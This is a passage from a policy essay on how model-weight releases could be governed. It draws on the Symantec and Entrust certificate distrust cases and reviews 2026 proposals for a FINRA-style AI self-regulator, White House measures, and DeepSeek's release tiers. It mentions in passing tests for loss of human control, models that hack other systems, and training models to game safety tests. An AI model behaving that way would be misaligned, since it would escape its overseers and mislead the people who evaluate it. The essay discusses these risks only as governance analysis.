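The first scandal came that September. For years, Symantec's staff had been creating test certificates for websites the company did not control, including Google's. *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (arkadiyt, 2018) puts the number at about 2,600. Symantec fired three employees, and Google made the company record all its certificates in public logs.

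In January 2017, someone posted evidence of more faulty certificates to a public Mozilla mailing list. Symantec had let four partner companies approve certificates with little supervision. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* reports that employees of one partner, CrossCert, overrode warnings in Symantec's system, and that Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. CrossCert had also narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until the 2017 investigation.

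On 23 March Google announced that the number of improperly issued certificates had grown from an initial 127 to at least 30,000. Mozilla counts only 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert. The larger figure appears to be roughly the total number of certificates the four partners had issued. Many of those may have been issued properly, but nobody could be sure.

Google proposed to reject Symantec's existing certificates in stages and limit new ones to nine months. Mozilla published a list of charges and gave Symantec until 20 April to respond. *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 2017) reports that Mozilla then dropped three charges for lack of evidence. By the end of July the browser makers had agreed on a softer plan, in which an independent company would issue Symantec's certificates while Symantec rebuilt its systems. Google moved the first deadline for replacing old certificates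 from August 2017 to April 2018.

Symantec decided to sell instead. On 2 August 2017 Symantec (2017) announced that DigiCert, another authority, would buy the business for about $950 million in cash and a stake of roughly 30% in DigiCert. The timetable in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) had three main dates:

- Chrome would reject anything that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017.
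- From about 17 April 2018, it would also reject certificates issued before June 2016.
- From about 23 October 2018, it would reject the rest.

Mozilla planned similar steps for Firefox in May and October 2018.

The process took 21 months from the first public evidence, and Symantec still received nearly a billion dollars. But the browser makers forced out a company with a huge market share, which is encouraging for an AI body whose members might seem too important to expel. Symantec's customers had time to get certificates elsewhere, and an AI developer's customers would need similar notice.

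### Entrust

Entrust's mistakes were much less dangerous. In March 2024 an outsider told the company that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust at first kept issuing certificates with the same fault. It argued that the missing link did not affect security and proposed changing the rule. It eventually agreed to revoke the certificates, but despite a five-day deadline, it had revoked only 55% of them by 1 May.

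Mozilla listed 15 incidents at Entrust that spring. In May, Mozilla wrote that the original faults had been relatively minor, but that Entrust's poor handling had made things much worse. Entrust had promised in 2020 to revoke faulty certificates on time. Mozilla now gave it until 7 June to explain itself and present a credible plan.

Google announced on 27 June that Chrome would reject any certificate Entrust issued after 11 November, citing six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. Mozilla followed on 31 July with a cutoff of 30 November. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, explained that Entrust's new promises were not meaningfully different from the ones it had broken. Apple chose 15 November, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust. Certificates issued before these dates would keep working until they expired.

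Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reports that Entrust's chief executive told customers the events behind the decision had "no security implications". He may have been right about the missing links, but a company that takes months to revoke harmless certificates might also be slow to revoke a dangerous one, and the browser makers had to judge that risk. On 29 January 2025, Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo. By September, Sectigo (2025) had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system.

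Browser makers don't remove a certificate authority from their lists for every violation. Mozilla (2024) counted 136 open incidents at many authorities between 1 January and 20 May 2024, and most of those authorities stayed on the lists. An AI body could be similarly patient with a developer that filed a safety report late, but it could not wait for a pattern of dangerous releases before acting.

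### How outsiders find faulty certificates

Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. A company can search these logs for certificates issued in its name without permission, and researchers can run programs that check thousands of certificates for errors. One of Symantec's unauthorized test certificates for www.google.com turned up in a log. Logging also makes it hard to evade a cutoff date by backdating a certificate, because the log adds its own signed timestamp. Chrome used that timestamp to decide which Entrust certificates to reject.

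However, logs show what a certificate contains but not whether the authority properly checked who requested it. CrossCert's records of its telephone checks were incomplete, so Symantec could not confirm that the checks had been done properly. Auditors missed some of the problems at Symantec's partners, and Symantec overlooked warnings in other audits.

Checking a model would be harder. Anyone can see that a developer has published a model's weights, but outsiders have to run the model, and perhaps retrain it, to find out how dangerous it is. A weight-release body would need to give independent testers access to the model before publication. A public register of planned releases and test results would help outsiders notice a missing test, but the body would still have to rely on the testers for the results.

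### Gatekeepers without a statute

The certificate system shows that a body without legal backing can bind its members if a few gatekeepers apply its rules. The browser makers also avoid FINRA's constitutional problems, because they don't exercise government power.

But browser makers have an advantage that AI gatekeepers, such as cloud providers or model-hosting sites, would lack. A certificate is useless unless a browser accepts it, and the browser checks it on each new visit. Google could therefore disable certificates that Symantec had issued years earlier. A hosting site could punish a developer for releasing weights, or perhaps deter the release, but it could not disable copies people had already downloaded.

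Browser makers also protect their own users when they reject a bad certificate. A hosting site's users want to download models, and the victims of misuse may never have visited the site. The site therefore has less reason to enforce a threshold, unless it fears lawsuits or public anger.

Gatekeepers also need to act together. In its 2017 proposal, Google noted that when only one browser rejects a certificate authority, people often blame the browser for the resulting errors. Browser makers can coordinate because there are so few of them. For model weights, a single hosting site outside the agreement would defeat a block, since anyone could download the file there. American gatekeepers could still hurt a foreign developer that wanted American customers or computing power, but a developer with enough of both at home could ignore them.

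### Who checks the browser makers?

Google and Mozilla can effectively end a certificate authority's business without asking a court or a government agency. A brokerage that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, but Symantec and Entrust had no comparable independent body to appeal to. Some participants in the Entrust discussion worried that Mozilla might interfere too much in the market. Entrust charged extra for a tool that automated certificate replacement, and one participant suggested that Mozilla require authorities to include such tools in the basic service. Another objected that customers should decide whether the price was fair.

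In their defence, browser makers have to decide which certificate authorities to trust on their users' behalf, since few people could judge one for themselves. Mozilla also handled both cases in public. It published its evidence against Symantec alongside the company's replies, and it withdrew charges it could not support. FINRA is less open about investigations that end informally. But openness varies among browser makers. Google complained in 2017 that Microsoft and Apple did not publicly discuss changes to their lists before making them.

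Google's conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. Google was setting up its own certificate authority in 2017, and a commenter in a forum thread started by sahsanu wondered whether this had influenced its treatment of Symantec. Google's final plan also exempted a few independently run authorities that operated under Symantec's. According to Mozilla, only Google and Apple remained in Symantec's programme for such authorities by April 2017, so the exemption probably covered Google's own certificates.

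There was a reasonable case for the exemption, because those authorities had separate systems and audits. Mozilla, which sells no certificates, also backed the plan, and Symantec's business went to DigiCert rather than to Google. Even so, Google was judging a company whose market it was entering. The same problem would arise in AI if a cloud provider sold its own hosted models and could shut out a rival for publishing weights. The decision would be easier to trust if an independent tester that the cloud provider had not chosen found that the rival's model was above the threshold.

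Punishing an authority also hurts websites that did nothing wrong. In the discussion of Google's 2017 proposal, one site owner complained that the earlier removal of another authority, StartCom, had broken his websites and left him with much higher costs. Google gave Symantec's customers more than a year to switch, and the later practice of rejecting only new certificates is less disruptive still. Even so, it can cause problems. Ayer (2024) warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that many other programs copy Mozilla's list, so Mozilla's decision would affect software well beyond Firefox. An AI gatekeeper could likewise spare a developer's existing customers by refusing only its new models, but the developer would then keep much of its income, and the penalty might be too small to deter it.

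## The 2026 plans for a FINRA-style AI body

Four proposals for an American AI self-regulator modelled on FINRA appeared between April and July 2026. They came from Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student; Google; Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; and, reportedly, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. Bessent's plan is not public. Under the other three, the body would check developers' safety practices or test models before launch, but none sets a level of danger above which publishing a model's weights would be banned and penalized.

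The general idea is a little older. In an article published by CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, apparently in 2024, Christopher Covino proposed that Congress let AI developers write and enforce their own standards under a federal agency, as the electricity industry does through NERC. He thought the Frontier Model Forum could grow into the role. He argued mainly that direct regulation looked impossible in Congress, whereas Republicans had sponsored a bill, with industry support, for a non-government regulator of cybersecurity at water utilities. He did not discuss open weights.

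### From a law student's article to the White House

Thomas published his first version on 29 April. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) linked to his article and named the proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO).

Meanwhile, the government was giving developers a reason to want fixed rules. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its newest models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners at launch to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He set out his plan on 14 July in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and told Axios he wanted the body running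 before the end of the year.

Three days later Bloomberg reported the Bessent plan in a story that Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Under the plan, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg could not establish which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what exactly the SEC would do.

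By mid-September Bessent sounded less supportive of a FINRA-style regulator. He told a House committee that the administration had spent six months developing a framework for AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But he did not mention one in the remarks reported there or in FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He warned against "regulatory capture" by the large labs and called for more American open-source models to compete with China's.

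Bessent also urged Congress not to exempt the labs from liability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss certain safety matters. An SRO would also need an exemption, from antitrust law. Bessent may distinguish permission to talk from immunity for harm, but his testimony gives little sign that he was still pushing for a body the labs would help run.

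### Members, supervisors and boards

Under all the plans, industry would fund the body and the federal government would supervise it. The plans differ on who sits on the board, and some leave large parts of the design open. The table includes CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

| Plan | Members | Supervisor | Board | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
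| Thomas, April | AI companies above a size set by law | A new agency | One seat per company, plus independent directors | Fines, suspension of a model, a bar in extreme cases |
| Google, June | Developers of frontier models | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Industry and independent directors, in unstated proportions | None stated |
| Hassabis, July | Labs whose models reach set benchmark scores | Federal, agency unnamed | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Exclusion from the US market, once passing the tests becomes compulsory |
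| Bessent, July | Not public | SEC | Not public | Not public |
| Thomas, late July | Developers of the largest models; foreign firms have no vote | A regulator built from part of CAISI | Elected industry directors and an independent majority | Extra tests and monitoring from the SRO; suspensions and large fines from the supervisor |

In April, Thomas wanted the Frontier Model Forum to become the SRO, with a board seat for every member. In his July design, members instead elect a smaller number of industry directors, which makes it harder for one company to push through a rule that suits only itself. Independent directors outnumber them by two or three, much as FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. Hassabis also told Axios that he wanted an independent majority, and he imagined that it would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Thomas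 would rather have directors who have experience confronting management, more like activist investors than eminent academics, because the technical staff would draft the rules and the board would judge them.

Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. It knows more than any other agency about overseeing SROs, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would move CAISI's model-testing staff out of the standards institute and build a regulator around them within the Commerce Department. He relies on the SRO's board for political independence, rather than on the supervising agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

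He also changed his funding proposal, from fees paid by the labs in April to a levy on companies that sell computing power in July. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, including people who run open-weight models on American servers. The law would set upper and lower limits for the levy. The levy would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer, although a cloud company that also develops frontier models would still be a large payer. The money would have to cover salaries of around $1 million a year for good AI engineers.

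In a smaller part of the July design, each developer would appoint safety officers, and anyone who signed off a required evaluation could need a licence from the SRO. Licensing could matter a good deal for enforcement because the SRO could revoke the licence of an individual who signed a false report, much as FINRA bars individuals.

### What a developer would have to do before launch

Under Google's plan for a FARO, each developer would publish its own safety framework, including risk thresholds and the precautions it would take at each one. An independent auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed the framework. Before launching a substantially new model, the company would also attest to the FARO that it had done so. Companies could respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits of the models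 themselves would come later, once the FARO had adopted standards to test them against.

In the first stage, a developer could pass an audit by following a framework that allowed it to publish dangerous weights. The chemical industry's certification programme had a similar flaw. But Google presents procedural audits as a temporary measure, and they could still expose a company that broke its own promises. A developer that wrote a weight-release threshold into its framework would at least have to attest that it had complied.

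Under Hassabis's plan, frontier labs would at first voluntarily share their models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber, biological and other severe risks, perhaps updating the tests every quarter. It would develop the first tests with the labs, but later build its own and keep the questions secret so that developers could not train models to pass. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis sets no deadline for making the tests compulsory and does not say what would happen to a company that released a model without passing.

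Thomas's April article gives the clearest account of a blocked release. In his example, a model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, and the developer must then run further safety tests and submit the results. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add precautions or abandon the release. A developer that releases the model without completing this process faces suspension of the model and fines with the force of federal law. If the SRO does nothing, the supervisor can go to court.

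This example contains most of the parts of a weight-release agreement: a measured threshold, a duty to stop and a penalty. But it suits a hosted model much better than an open one. The developer of a hosted model could meet the precautions requirement by adding a filter, and the SRO could suspend the model by ordering the developer to switch it off. Neither measure would work on published weights. Apart from barring the company from business, the only meaningful penalty would be the fine, and Thomas does not say how large it would be.

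### How the plans treat open and foreign models

Thomas did not address open weights in April. Google's section on frontier AI has no separate rule for them either. It mentions weights only in saying that developers should protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfer, which concerns theft. An open-weight developer would presumably have to make the same attestation before launch as other developers.

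Hassabis writes that his framework "could" apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. Axios reported this as "would", which is firmer than his wording. He told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control might have today's cyber capabilities and much graver biological and nuclear ones. But he does not say in the essay whether an open model would face a stricter test than a hosted one. If both took the same test with their safeguards on, the open model could pass and then become dangerous once someone removed the safeguards. His requirement that labs help fix serious faults after release would also be less effective for open models.

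Thomas's July design covers open-weight models in the most detail. He assumes that developers of foreign open-weight models have no incentive to comply, so he puts the duties on the American companies that deploy them. The supervisor, not the SRO, would write these rules. It would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded safety tests, and companies could deploy only models on the registry. Each company would also attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. Whoever resubmitted a failed model with a proposed fix would have to pay for the second test.

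The law would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering access to foreign hosted models until the SRO had certified the American version. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Thomas doubts that Congress would let a Chinese company help write American rules, and foreign nationals could not get the clearances needed to take part in sensitive tests.

The registry would regulate the use of weights after publication. A criminal who downloads an unregistered model and runs it on his own machines has no reason to consult the registry, and Thomas does not say whether sites such as Hugging Face could still offer the file for download. He accepts that his rules would cover companies better than individuals, but thinks companies account for most of the use and much of the risk. That may be true of AI in general, but it is less convincing for the misuse that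 a weight-release threshold is supposed to prevent.

Still, the registry could deter some developers from publishing, because a model that failed the test would lose its American business customers. Suppose this loss lowered the score for releasing by 3 points in the earlier table of invented scores. A developer would then do better to hold back if its rival held back (6 points against 5), but to release if its rival released (1 against 0). The registry alone would therefore support an agreement only among developers who trusted one another to hold back. A developer with few American customers would lose less than 3 points and might release whatever its rival did.

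Bloomberg's account of the Bessent plan does not address open weights. Bessent later called for more American open-source models, which suggests that he would not want a strict limit on them, though he could consistently support open models in general and a ban on publishing the most dangerous ones.

### The rival designs

Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also want outside tests of frontier models, but neither uses FINRA as a template. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals with Hassabis's. Amodei bases his on the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that decides which aircraft may fly. His agency could block a model's release from its first day, with no voluntary period. Altman bases his on the International Atomic Energy Agency and proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to markets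 and frontier models to make them comply.

Amodei's agency has a clear advantage in stopping a release of weights, because its officials could issue a binding order immediately, without the constitutional problem that a private body would face. Thomas replies that Congress has never given a direct regulator the high salaries, industry funding and fast procedures it has repeatedly allowed SROs. He admits that Congress could do so in theory, so the choice depends partly on a guess about what Congress would do. An SRO that tested models for an agency with Amodei's blocking power would combine the two designs.

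Altman's forum is the only one of these proposals that starts from the problem of holdouts abroad. A country that wanted access to American models would have a reason to restrain its own developers. That access would be less useful to China, which has capable models of its own.

OpenAI's separate plan for domestic regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend precautions but could not approve or block the model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties only as it acquires the staff to perform them, and that a single gatekeeper would be a mistake. It proposes no special rule for open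 weights but, like Google, mentions securing weights before release.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. The requirement is even weaker for open weights, because a well-staffed CAISI that finished on time and found a model extremely dangerous still could not stop the developer from publishing it. Publicly ignoring the findings would embarrass the developer, but so would breaking a voluntary pledge.

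The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would give the rule-making to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the checking to private organizations, according to a text dated 22 July. Large frontier developers would publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit of whether they had followed it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire a verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. Verifiers would have to be independent of the AI industry and could lose their licence if models they had approved proved unsafe. Industry would therefore have much less influence over the rules than in an SRO.

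The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. Such a change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would also have to publish a report on the model and its assessments, but it could publish the report and the weights at the same time, so no one would have time to read it and object before the release. The penalty for breaking the reporting rules is up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that published weights and withheld the report for 30 days could owe $30 million. Publishing the report would stop the penalty from growing, but the weights would remain on the internet.

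Emergency orders are the bill's stronger tool. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's deployment after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so an order could forbid the publication of weights. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer, which might include a hosting site. By default, it would cover modified versions of the model.

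An order like this could stop a release if the Secretary learned of the danger in time. A verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. But only very large developers would have a verifier, and a smaller company could build a dangerous open model too. The Secretary would also have to judge each model separately. Under the bill, verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Reasonable people could disagree about that for almost any open model, so a developer could not be sure in advance which models it could publish.

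### Who would control the body

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compare an industry-funded AI body with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. Nguyen and colleagues put little trust in an independent board majority because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They propose funding the safety standards from outside the industry, letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and having institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organization RAND, carry out the evaluations.

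*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026, Tech Policy Press) makes a related criticism of the FARO. It points out that the companies would fund the body, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google also wants that board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", and Gondwe fears that a company's release schedule could quietly become part of the national interest. He wants a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law and administered independently, limits on officials moving between the FARO and the companies, and public summaries of the audits.

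Thomas has the fullest answer. Besides the independent majority and the levy, his plan includes a supervisor that could punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules, demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's version was inadequate. He also expects members to want their rivals scrutinized. That may work for most safety rules, since some company will usually gain from strict enforcement. But if all the members hoped to publish weights, they would all want a lenient threshold.

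Google proposes federal oversight, with an ultimate veto, and some independent directors. It argues that audits should be confidential because they may contain trade secrets or security findings that others could misuse. That justifies withholding details of how a model helps with a weapon, but not the fact that it failed a test. Hassabis proposes independent experts and tests that the labs have not seen, though he expects most of the money to come from industry. Bessent's answer, if his plan has one, is not public. Thomas responds to the further charge that such a body would shield incumbents from startups and open-source developers by arguing that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train, so compliance would add little to the barrier to entry.

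Nguyen and colleagues raise two problems that would remain even if nobody doubted the body's independence. The first is that developers currently decide for each release whether evaluators may see a model, and Hassabis's voluntary period would leave that decision with them. A developer planning a controversial open release could decline. Nguyen and colleagues would tie funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The second problem is that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If it held copies of the weights, a single theft could cause the kind of release it existed to prevent, so it would be safer for its staff to test each model on the developer's servers.

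The other problem is measurement. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the science of testing frontier models is too immature to certify a model at a given time, since models keep changing. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring. That makes sense for a hosted model, which the developer can correct after release. But a weight-release body would have to judge the model itself at the time of release, however uncertain the tests, and allow for how users might later retrain it.

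## What AI developers and governments have adopted so far

The plans for an AI self-regulator were not carried out, but the White House and some developers adopted weaker measures. In August 2026, the White House presented a framework for testing models before release. In September, six American companies signed a safety accord with President Trump, and in December, DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing weights. Of the three, only DeepSeek's policy limits the publication of weights, and DeepSeek alone decides whether it has complied.

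| | Testing framework, August | White House accord, September | DeepSeek policy, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of closed models who volunteer | Six American companies | DeepSeek |
| What triggers it | "State-of-the-art" capability and a national-security risk | Training or deploying a frontier model | Matching the strongest existing models in a risk area |
| Who checks | Government officials | An internal team and an outside auditor | DeepSeek's staff and ethics committee |
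| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |
| Who stands behind it | The White House, informally | Nobody | Nobody outside DeepSeek |

### Government tests that leave out open models

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary testing programme. According to Fudan University, the order allows a developer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and government can test it together. The order did not make clear whether the programme would treat open and closed models differently.

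The White House told AI companies at a closed-door meeting on 4 August that it would not test their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The White House had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. The framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so American open-weight models are exempt too.

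The government currently asks to see models that their developers could withdraw after launch, but not open-weight models, which nobody could withdraw. There is a case for leaving out the Chinese ones. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. The government can also download a published model and test it without anyone's permission. But by then it is too late to stop the release, and an American open-weight developer might well have agreed to an earlier test.

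The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. China's state news agency reports that an exempt model might face review later if its capabilities jumped (新华网, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

Even an extended framework would be a poor basis for a weight-release threshold. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", and that various officials would run the reviews instead of a single agency. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, so developers could not hold one another to a threshold that some of them had not seen.

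The administration sees an advantage in keeping oversight flexible. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of being approved. He was exaggerating, but slow rulemaking is a real problem. FINRA takes four months to change a rule, and NERC takes much longer. A supervisor could address this by updating its tests often while keeping the danger threshold fixed and public.

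The framework has no penalty, but some people in the industry think it would be risky to skip the review. June's export controls on Anthropic's models gave them reason to think so. Officials could perhaps put similar pressure on a company that was about to publish dangerous weights, but they would have to know about the model first.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump signed a short accord with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train or deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

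1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

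None of the layers limits the publication of weights, which is unsurprising, since four of the six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had signed the July statement defending open weights. The first layer is also poorly suited to open models, because a developer cannot monitor a model that other people are running on their own machines. A strict auditor might therefore conclude that an open release fails the accord's standard. But the auditor would report this to a committee of the developer's board, and the developer could still publish the weights.

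Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Signatories might still face action under existing law, because the FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that claimed to have commissioned audits when it had not could face the same kind of accusation. No signatory promised to withhold weights, so publishing them would not break a promise.

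The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is how an SRO might begin. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The accord says that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time" but does not ask Congress to do so now.

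California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address private verifiers and auditors. Crowell & Moring describes the state's new laws as creating a validation process for AI auditors, and adds that Illinois requires safety audits. Validation could keep out incompetent auditors, and perhaps ones too friendly to their clients. It would not by itself establish how dangerous a model must be before its weights should stay private, or give auditors the power to block a release.

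### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force, and its other leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

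Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for safety and security standards. Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. His permission alone would not make membership compulsory or protect members from antitrust suits. An SRO with no other backing would have about as much power over a member that refused to comply as the Frontier Model Forum has now.

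The federal government's next steps dealt with existing law and did not give the accord an enforcer. The Force first met in late October to discuss whether liability laws could hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a separate task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI, act as the department's contact with the Force, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors could prosecute a criminal who misused a published model, but they would have a harder time prosecuting the company that had legally published it.

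### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December. The journalist 程 (2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the AI. For each, DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

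DeepSeek then compares the model with other companies' models and places it in one of three levels for each risk:

- **L1:** The model is below the strongest open-weight model in DeepSeek's reference group. DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats that open-weight model but falls short of the frontier reference group, which represents the leading hosted models. DeepSeek must analyse how close the remaining risk comes to a "red line", give priority to safeguards that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. The company's ethics committee must approve the release.
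- **L3:** The model matches or beats the frontier group. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a margin of safety, which it must document internally.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The filters on DeepSeek's servers are not released with the weights, and the policy accounts for this. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek must test every model it plans to publish in all four risk areas, with those filters off. This is a much better test for an open model than trying out the hosted version. Retraining a model to misbehave before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is a harder test, but neither journalist mentions DeepSeek doing this.

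Comparing DeepSeek's models with others is sensible because, if people can already download an equally dangerous model, DeepSeek would protect them very little by withholding its own. But it also means that other companies' releases can change the level assigned to a DeepSeek model. Suppose, with invented scores, that the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of biological risk and the leading hosted models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2, so it needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open Kimi K3, then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it is no safer than before.

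The upper threshold also moves. A DeepSeek model that scores 85 is L3 while the leading hosted models score 80, but it becomes L2 once they reach 90. Hosted models keep improving, so DeepSeek could eventually publish almost any model under the lower levels' rules by waiting.

DeepSeek has some protection against this drift. Its risk estimates record how much a release would add to the cumulative danger as well as its individual effect, which might expose a series of small steps that together add too much risk. The red line could also stay fixed while the reference models improve. But 程 lists the red-line analysis as a requirement only for L2 and L3. If another developer published a model beyond the red line, DeepSeek could treat a slightly weaker model of its own as L1 and skip the analysis.

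A policy like DeepSeek's could support restraint among developers who all followed it, but a release by even one developer who didn't would loosen the rules for the rest.

### Who judges DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them. This gives the safety staff a formal say in a release, but every member works for the company that wants to publish. Chemical companies also graded themselves under the Responsible Care program, with poor results on pollution.

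Under the policy, DeepSeek promises to publish a document with each general-purpose model that summarizes the model's test results, including any from outside evaluators, and gives DeepSeek's reasons for releasing it. DeepSeek also hired Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia AI published the results on 25 November. An evaluator could do the same job for a weight-release body if it finished before the weights went online and DeepSeek could not choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

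The margin of safety is harder to check. 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify it, and since the record is internal, outsiders may never see the answer. 刘 doubts more generally whether AI companies will keep their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek has an obvious conflict of this kind, because it reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in the same document.

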